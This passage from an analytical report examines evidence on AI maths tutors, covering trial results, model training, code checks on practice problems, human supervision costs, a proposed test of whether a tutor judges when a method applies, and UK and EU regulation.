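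The likely reason is that pupils hardly used Khanmigo. Although 96% sent it at least one message, the typical pupil sent none on two-thirds of the days they practised. When pupils made a mistake during an exercise session, they typically messaged it only 17% of the time. Most messages were answers of a word or two, or clicks on suggested prompts, and only 14.5% contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. Barshay (2026), in *Students didn't get answers from Khanmigo. They didn't want its questions, either*, reports that many pupils tried to get the answer from it and largely stopped using it when it refused.

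In January 2026, Khan Academy began opening Khanmigo's chat window automatically when an exercise loaded, but Oreopoulos and Low found no detectable change in how often pupils wrote to the tutor. Khan Academy has since redesigned Khanmigo to step in after a pupil gets a problem wrong.

The result is mildly reassuring about harm, since an unsupervised tutor was available for two years and average scores went up. But pupils who didn't talk to the tutor can't have picked up many of its mistakes, so we can't tell from the trial what would happen if they relied on it.

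Low use is common with this kind of software. LA School Report describes a study of another AI tutoring program in which pupils averaged about two minutes a week in one district and five in another, instead of the intended two half-hour sessions. Pupils used Goblins more. It is a mathematics practice website with an AI tutor that can talk and draw on a virtual whiteboard. Its makers offered it to 6,000 middle schoolers in Arizona in 2025–26, and half of them used it for at least two problems a week, though only 6% reached half an hour a week.

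Teachers chose the problems for Goblins and could upload their own, but they didn't check the tutor's replies as pupils received them. Pupils who did at least two problems a week scored 0.11 standard deviations higher on a state-style year-end test than similar pupils who did fewer or none. But the study wasn't a randomised experiment. Some teachers set Goblins problems for whole classes while others didn't use it, and the pupils who used it more may have been keener on mathematics.

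Oreopoulos and Low cite two other trials that found larger benefits. In eleven Ghanaian schools, pupils who used a mathematics tutor called Rori through WhatsApp in two school sessions a week gained about 0.36 standard deviations. In the other trial, a test given immediately after the lesson showed that Harvard physics students learned roughly twice as much from an AI tutor built for the course as from a well-designed class. In both trials, someone had set aside time for students to use the tutor.

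How AI help fits into the exercises may also matter. In *Making AI Tutoring Productive*, Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues (2026) tested AI help together with a rule that pupils keep practising until they get three answers right in a row. The rule alone didn't improve scores on a later test. Scores were most encouraging when AI help was part of the routine, but the gains were marginally significant and came mainly from material pupils had practised.

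### An AI tutor compared with a teacher

Two studies from Cambridge in late 2026 compared AI tutors with people. Megan Ennion and Ros McLellan, from the university's Faculty of Education, worked with students aged 16 to 18 at an English sixth-form college. Ennion (2025) explains in *How can we … examine the impact of interactions with LLM chatbot tutors* that the students attempted up to eight questions designed to be too hard for them. They were randomly assigned help from a human teacher, a simplified version of Khanmigo, or the internet. They could use the help however they liked, and apparently nobody checked the AI's replies first.

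The results favoured the teacher in most respects, according to a Chinese-language Xinhua report on East Money, *AI tutoring falls short of teachers in helping students master hard problems* (2026). Students with the teacher solved the most problems and reported the biggest fall in difficulty between the first 20-minute round and the second. Afterwards, 5.8% of them said they felt stressed, compared with 19.2% of those with the AI tutor and 32% of those with internet search. With 154 questionnaires in all, these percentages represent about 3, 10 and 16 students.

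Students with the AI tutor reported more effort in the second round than those with the teacher. This could mean that the AI kept them trying, or that they had to work harder because its help was less useful. Downes (2026), in a commentary on *Human tutoring, generative AI tutoring and independent internet search*, suggests that human tutors may be better at motivating and challenging students, or that machines offer a different kind of support. The experiment measured how students worked while they had help and did not test what they could do later without it.

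In the other study, Cambridge University Press & Assessment, the university's publisher and exam board, found AI teaching largely accurate but less effective than human tuition. This study is probably separate, since the organisation presents it as its own. Tes adds that one AI tool struggled to give high-quality feedback. If the AI's mathematics was mostly right, mathematical errors are unlikely to be the main reason it taught less well.

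### What the trials leave untested

The trials give better evidence of harm from over-reliance, and of wasted effort when pupils disengage, than of harm from wrong mathematics, partly because of their design. The LearnLM supervisors could remove errors before pupils saw them, and Khanmigo's pupils seldom read enough of its replies for errors to matter. The standard chatbot in Turkey made frequent errors but also gave pupils ready-made answers, so the effects of the two are hard to separate. The best evidence that undetected errors reduce learning comes from the chatbot experiment in science and technology, which was not a school trial.

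To isolate the effect of human checking, researchers could give two groups of pupils the same tutor and have people correct its messages in only one group. Pupils in the other group would see some errors that the researchers could have prevented, which is a good reason to keep the trial short and correct the errors at the end.

None of the trials appears to have measured whether pupils could choose a method. LearnLM's next-topic question comes closest, because pupils had to answer it without help. But each Eedi unit covers one topic, and a pupil who has just begun a unit on multiplying decimals doesn't have to work out that multiplication is needed. Standardised tests mix topics, but a total score doesn't show whether a pupil chose the wrong method or made a mistake in carrying out the right one.

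A tutor that over-applied shortcuts could therefore raise pupils' scores on every measure used so far while teaching them to use the shortcuts on problems they don't suit. Benny's test results were misleading in the same way. Nemeth and colleagues' adaptivity score, already used for children's choice of subtraction method, is a suitable measure. A trial could end with a short test, scored in the same way, that includes 98 × 14 and 73 × 14 and asks pupils to show their working.

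## Ways to reduce the risk

An AI tutor can choose a poor method, misjudge whether a method applies, write a bad practice problem or miss the misconception behind a pupil's answer. No single safeguard deals well with all four. There is least evidence for the safeguards against misjudging whether a method applies, which is the central failure in SenseMath.

### Training the model

Zhuang and colleagues tried to teach number sense to Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, using 500 problems from the MATH collection. They paired shortcut-style solutions written by GPT-5.1 with long step-by-step ones. They then used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which adjusts a model's parameters to make the preferred solution in each pair more likely relative to the other. For comparison, they trained one version to prefer the long solutions.

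Here are Qwen3-8B's results, in per cent, on 200 problems kept out of the training.

| DPO training | Accuracy, step-by-step prompt | Accuracy, number-sense prompt | Shortcut use, number-sense prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.5 | 65.0 | 36.5 |
| Shortcuts preferred | 67.0 | 64.0 | 33.5 |
| Long solutions preferred | 66.0 | 60.0 | 34.5 |
| Combined set, shortcuts preferred | 62.5 | 68.0 | 23.5 |

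The paper highlights a rise from 65.0% to 68.0%, which is six more problems out of 200, for the best of six trained versions. With the step-by-step prompt, the same version got four fewer problems right than the untrained model. On a test of this size, chance can move a score by about six percentage points either way. The trained model also used shortcuts less often than before, so better number sense probably doesn't explain the gain.

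Llama's best version improved from 21.5% to 37.5% with the step-by-step prompt, which is too large a gain to attribute to chance. But its shortcut use under the number-sense prompt fell from 44.5% to 16.0%. It seems to have become better at solving these problems in general.

The researchers didn't repeat the applicability task on the trained models, so nobody knows whether the models' judgement of when a method applies changed. Rewarding shortcut solutions could worsen their overuse. Training for judgement would also need control items, problems that the shortcut doesn't simplify. For 73 × 14, the preferred reply would point out that subtracting from 100 still leaves 27 × 14 to work out, and the rejected reply would use the trick anyway.

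Petukhova, Nguyen and Kochmar (2026), in *Towards Pedagogically Aligned LLM Tutors for Math Mistake Remediation*, trained models to respond to students' mistakes. The models first learned to imitate the tutor's side of about 38,000 conversations. They then learned to prefer good replies over bad ones through direct preference optimization (DPO) on 29,390 pairs of replies to wrong solutions. GPT-5 wrote the good reply in each pair, and GPT-4.1 made the bad one by introducing a single flaw, such as a factual error or giving away the final answer.

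The researchers also varied what the model could see. Some versions saw only the conversation, while others also saw a checked solution, a note on whether the pupil was right, or both. The table shows the percentage of replies that GPT-5 judged factually sound.

| Model | Pupil was wrong | Pupil was right |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 2 | 24 |
| Trained, conversation only | 42 | 54 |
| Trained, with solution and note | 43 | 76 |
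| The same, after extra training on numbers | 57 | 82 |
| GPT-5 | 97 | 95 |

In the DPO versions, the solution and note made the model much less likely to make a mistake when the pupil was right, but hardly helped when the pupil was wrong. The model often copied an incorrect number from the problem or the pupil's work, so the researchers added 20,000 pairs with altered numbers. The added pairs helped, but 43% of replies to wrong solutions still failed the check.

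Human annotators judged the replies less harshly. In 35 comparisons, they preferred the best trained model's reply to GPT-5's 54% of the time, mostly because GPT-5 tended to reveal the answer. The two automatic judges differed widely on GPT-5's replies: GPT-5 itself rated 76% of them as giving the pupil a clear next step, while a smaller model built for judging tutors rated 20% that way. No pupils took part, and none of the training criteria covered whether a method suits a problem.

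### Limiting what the tutor works from

The makers of a constrained tutor can supply a checked solution to guard against wrong answers and a list of likely misconceptions to help with diagnosis. To guard against wrong verdicts, they can also supply the conditions under which each method is worth using. A note on the subtract-from-100 trick might contain this:

- Use it for multiplication when one number is 1, 2 or 3 below 100.
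- It saves work because the gap is easy to multiply by the other number.
- It suits 98 × 14, but 73 × 14 leaves 27 × 14 to work out.
- It doesn't suit 98 ÷ 14.

Ordinary code can check the first condition and give the model the result, as the rules in an older intelligent tutoring system would. This should be very reliable for methods that have a note, but it doesn't help with a method a pupil has invented. The "1, 2 or 3" is also a teacher's judgement about when the trick stops being worthwhile, and other teachers might choose a different limit.

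A model may also ignore information its makers supply. *Problems with Large Language Models for Learner Modelling* (Hooshyar, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which Borchers and Shou took 75 scenarios from a traditional tutoring system and removed one piece of information at a time, such as the system's hint or the pupil's wrong steps. The replies of three language models changed detectably only when the wrong steps were missing. In Lee and colleagues' work with simulated pupils, telling the tutor about the wrong misconception made little difference.

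Hooshyar and colleagues argue for keeping the record of what a pupil knows outside the language model. They compared a language model with deep knowledge tracing, which uses a neural network to track what a pupil knows. Given a question that a pupil later got right and one that a pupil got wrong, the network rated the first as more likely to be answered correctly 83% of the time. Even after training on the same task, the language model did about 6% worse, and it sometimes moved its estimate of a pupil's skill in the wrong direction.

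A tutor could use such a network to pick the next topic and a language model to hold the conversation. But the network tracks only the skills its designers label. If they label "multiplying by near-hundreds" but not "deciding when to subtract from 100", a pupil who overuses the trick but calculates accurately will appear to have mastered the topic.

Eedi is preparing a larger test of a constrained tutor. Eedi's *Announcing the first US RCT of our constrained AI Tutor with Accelerate* (2026) describes a tutor that starts a short conversation when a pupil's answer reveals a particular misconception, then returns the pupil to the lesson. The year-long trial will include at least 500 pupils in two American school districts and has no results yet. People will supervise the tutor's output, so even a good result won't show that the constraints are enough without supervision.

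### Checking a practice problem with code

Code can catch many bad practice problems before a pupil sees them. GPT-4.1-mini wrote this pair for SenseMath's category on estimating products by rounding to powers of ten:

- Strong: 1,980 × 2,050, with 4,000,000 as the answer
- Control: 1,873 × 2,147, with 4,019,531 as the answer

SenseMath's program multiplied out the strong problem, got 4,059,000, and marked the model's answer wrong. The model had given its estimate as the exact answer, like the pupil who wrote 48 × 21 = 1,000. The program also rejected the shortcut because the model had rounded both numbers to 2,000, which isn't a power of ten.

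The control's answer passed, although the exact product is 4,021,331. A check on problems for pupils should insist on the exact answer.

A tutor's makers might want a looser rule for the shortcut. For example, they could round each number to one significant figure and require that

|estimate − exact product| / exact product < 5%

For 1,980 × 2,050, the error is 59,000 / 4,059,000, or about 1.5%, so the shortcut now passes. But the control also rounds to 2,000 × 2,000, with an error of 0.5%, so the shortcut is more accurate on the problem where it is supposed to fail. A pupil would learn nothing from this pair about when to round, so the code should reject it and ask the model for another.

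Discarding failed attempts and trying again takes little computation. GPT-4.1-mini passed all six of SenseMath's checks on 17 of 96 attempts, so if every attempt had the same chance, it would need about six attempts per usable pair. A tutor's makers could run this overnight and store the results. They could also use a program instead of the model to choose numbers that fit a rule and calculate the answers, as Zhuang and colleagues did for the benchmark itself.

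The same code could apply known misconceptions to each new problem and reject problems where a faulty rule gives the right answer, such as (−8) − (−5). It can't easily check an explanation in words, such as Qwen3-8B's claim that 2,500 is roughly 10,000, and it will miss any shortcut or misconception that the programmer hasn't thought of.

### What people can review

A person who approves every message could in principle catch all four kinds of failure, though bad advice that contains no false statement is easy to miss. Pupils in the LearnLM trial never used the AI without supervision, although Stanford SCALE's *Research Notes* takes the trial as a sign that AI can be reliable on its own.

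The main drawback of supervision is the cost of staff. If each of the 450,000 pupils in the British plan had half an hour of tutoring a week, and one supervisor could watch four chats at once for 25 hours a week, the plan would need 450,000 × 0.5 / (4 × 25) = 2,250 supervisors. That is a large workforce, though much smaller than the 9,000 people that one-to-one human tutoring would need on the same assumptions.

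Reviewing a sample of messages afterwards is much cheaper. If a fraction *r* of messages have a fault, and the reviewer always recognises it, the chance of finding at least one in a random sample of *n* is:

1 − (1 − *r*)ⁿ

If 5% of a tutor's messages contain a fault, a reviewer who reads 59 messages at random has a 95% chance of finding at least one. At the rate of factual errors found in the LearnLM trial, about 0.14%, the reviewer would have to read almost 2,200. Sampling is therefore a good way to find frequent faults, such as recommending the same trick everywhere, but not rare ones. Reviewers could improve the odds by sampling only messages that recommend a method. Pupils will already have read any bad advice the reviewers find, so somebody has to correct it with them.

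Teachers can also set the problems and leave the conversation to the tutor. This takes a few minutes for a whole class, removes most of the risk of bad practice problems, and lets the teacher choose contrasting problems such as 98 × 14 and 73 × 14. The tutor can still give bad advice about either problem.

### A model that advises a human tutor

Another option is for the model to make suggestions to a human tutor, who stays in charge of the conversation. Tutor CoPilot, developed by researchers at Stanford, works this way. When a tutor in an online chat asks for help, the system offers possible replies based on the last ten messages. The tutor can edit the suggestions, ask for new ones or pick a different strategy, such as simplifying the question or giving a similar problem.

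J-PAL's *Human-AI Cooperation to Improve Tutoring in the United States* summarises a two-month trial in 2024 with 783 tutors and 1,013 pupils, mostly from low-income families. The researchers gave 388 randomly chosen tutors access to Tutor CoPilot. Those tutors' pupils passed the short test at the end of a lesson 66% of the time, compared with 62% for the other tutors' pupils. Among pupils of lower-rated tutors, the pass rate was 65% with Tutor CoPilot and 56% without it.

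Tutors with access to the tool were also more likely to ask pupils to explain their thinking. This suggests the benefit came largely from better questioning, as it may have with LearnLM. Some tutors found suggestions too advanced for their pupils and simplified them, so human review corrected some problems. But the trial didn't record whether tutors caught suggestions with poorly chosen methods. The less experienced tutors, who gained most from the tool, may also be the least able to reject its bad advice.

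The model cost $1,419.66 for the whole trial, or about $20 per tutor a year, not counting the tutors' wages, which are the main expense of any tutoring scheme. The short tests covered the lesson just taught, and the trial wasn't designed to measure effects on end-of-year state tests.

### Where no human tutor is available

Tutor CoPilot can't help a pupil who has no tutor. If a person had to approve every message, she might get no help at all, or she might turn to a general chatbot with fewer safeguards than a tutor built for schools. The Ghanaian trial of Rori is some evidence that automated tutoring can be worth having where teachers are scarce.

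This is a good case for allowing some autonomous tutors, but the standard chatbot in Bastani and colleagues' Turkish trial showed that a tutor can be worse than none. A school without human tutors therefore has more reason than others to insist on constraints and code checks, which cost little per pupil once built. Many schools could also afford to review a sample of conversations each week.

### A test of judgement before release

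A developer or a group of schools could test a tutor's applicability judgement without involving any pupils. Each question would name a method, and the questions would come in matched pairs, like these:

| Method | Suitable | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Subtract from 100 | 98 × 14 | 73 × 14 |
| Compare each fraction's gap from 1 | 10/11 and 11/12 | 5/11 and 4/9 |

Controls are easy to get wrong. For the second row, 4/11 and 5/12 would be a poor control. Neither fraction is near 1, but their gaps from 1 are 7/11 and 7/12, which are easy to compare, so the method works. 5/11 and 4/9 would be a better control because their gaps, 6/11 and 5/9, are no easier to compare than the original fractions. At least two teachers should try the named method on every control and discard any on which they disagree.

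The test should use the finished product, with the settings and instructions that pupils will get, and should let the tutor work on the problem before answering. Half the questions could ask whether a particular method will help, such as "Will subtracting from 100 help with 73 × 14?" The other half could ask for a good way to do the calculation, since pupils rarely ask about a method by name. A tutor that replies "No, but here is another way" should get full credit if the other way is sensible.

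Suppose there are 100 pairs, and the tutor accepts the method on 92 of the suitable problems and rejects it on 85 of the controls. Its discrimination score is 0.92 + 0.85 − 1 = 0.77, and chance could move this by about 0.09 either way. With only 20 pairs, the margin would be about 0.2. Twenty pairs are therefore enough to distinguish this tutor from GPT-4.1-mini, which scored 0.05 in SenseMath, but not to choose between two good products.

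No research has yet established what score is high enough. One sensible benchmark would be how mathematics teachers score on the same questions. Teachers should also read a sample of the tutor's explanations, because it can reach the right verdict but give a reason that would mislead a pupil. The developer would need to keep some questions secret and repeat the test whenever the underlying model changes.

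A high score would show that the tutor gives good advice on the tested methods. A trial would still be needed to find out whether pupils learn to choose methods well from that advice.

### What the rules require

In England, the main guidance is the Department for Education's *Generative AI* product safety standards, updated in January 2026. Under these standards, suppliers should back any claims about a product with "robust and transparent evidence", test it with a realistic range of users and uses, and test new versions for safety before release. Products should not convey unjustified confidence.

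The most detailed standards on learning are about over-reliance. Under these standards, a product should start with hints, ask pupils to attempt a step, and show a full solution only after a genuine attempt. It should also report to teachers how often pupils try to get it to do their work. These rules fit the evidence from Turkey well. However, they could make it harder to teach pupils to recognise when a shortcut applies, because they rule out showing complete worked examples by default, and comparing two worked methods is one of the better ways to teach flexibility.

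The standards don't include a test of mathematical teaching. A company that advertises a mathematics tutor should have evidence for its claims, but the department doesn't say what evidence would count, so a company could meet the standards without testing whether its tutor can judge when a method applies. The national benchmarks that the government is preparing could provide such a test if they include matched problems of the kind described above.

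The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on systems it classes as high-risk. In education, these include systems for deciding admissions, evaluating learning outcomes and detecting cheating in tests. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reports that amendments in force since 27 July 2026 delay these duties from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), systems already on the market by then must comply only if their makers substantially modify them later, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

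These duties would probably not apply to most tutors. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) would not classify tutoring systems as high-risk if they only give feedback and guidance, or if pupils choose to use them on their own. But a learning assistant would be high-risk if teachers used its end-of-unit reports to help decide grades.

The final guidelines could set a different boundary. The Act, as reproduced in Eduverse's *Classification of high-risk AI systems*, covers the evaluation of learning outcomes even when the evaluation is meant to "steer the learning process". That could include a tutor that chooses the next exercise based on a pupil's last answer.

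Under the Commission's interpretation, if two tutors gave a pupil the same bad advice about 73 × 14, only the one whose reports were intended for grading would be high-risk. That tutor would have to meet general requirements on matters such as accuracy and human oversight, but it would not specifically have to show that it teaches mathematics soundly.
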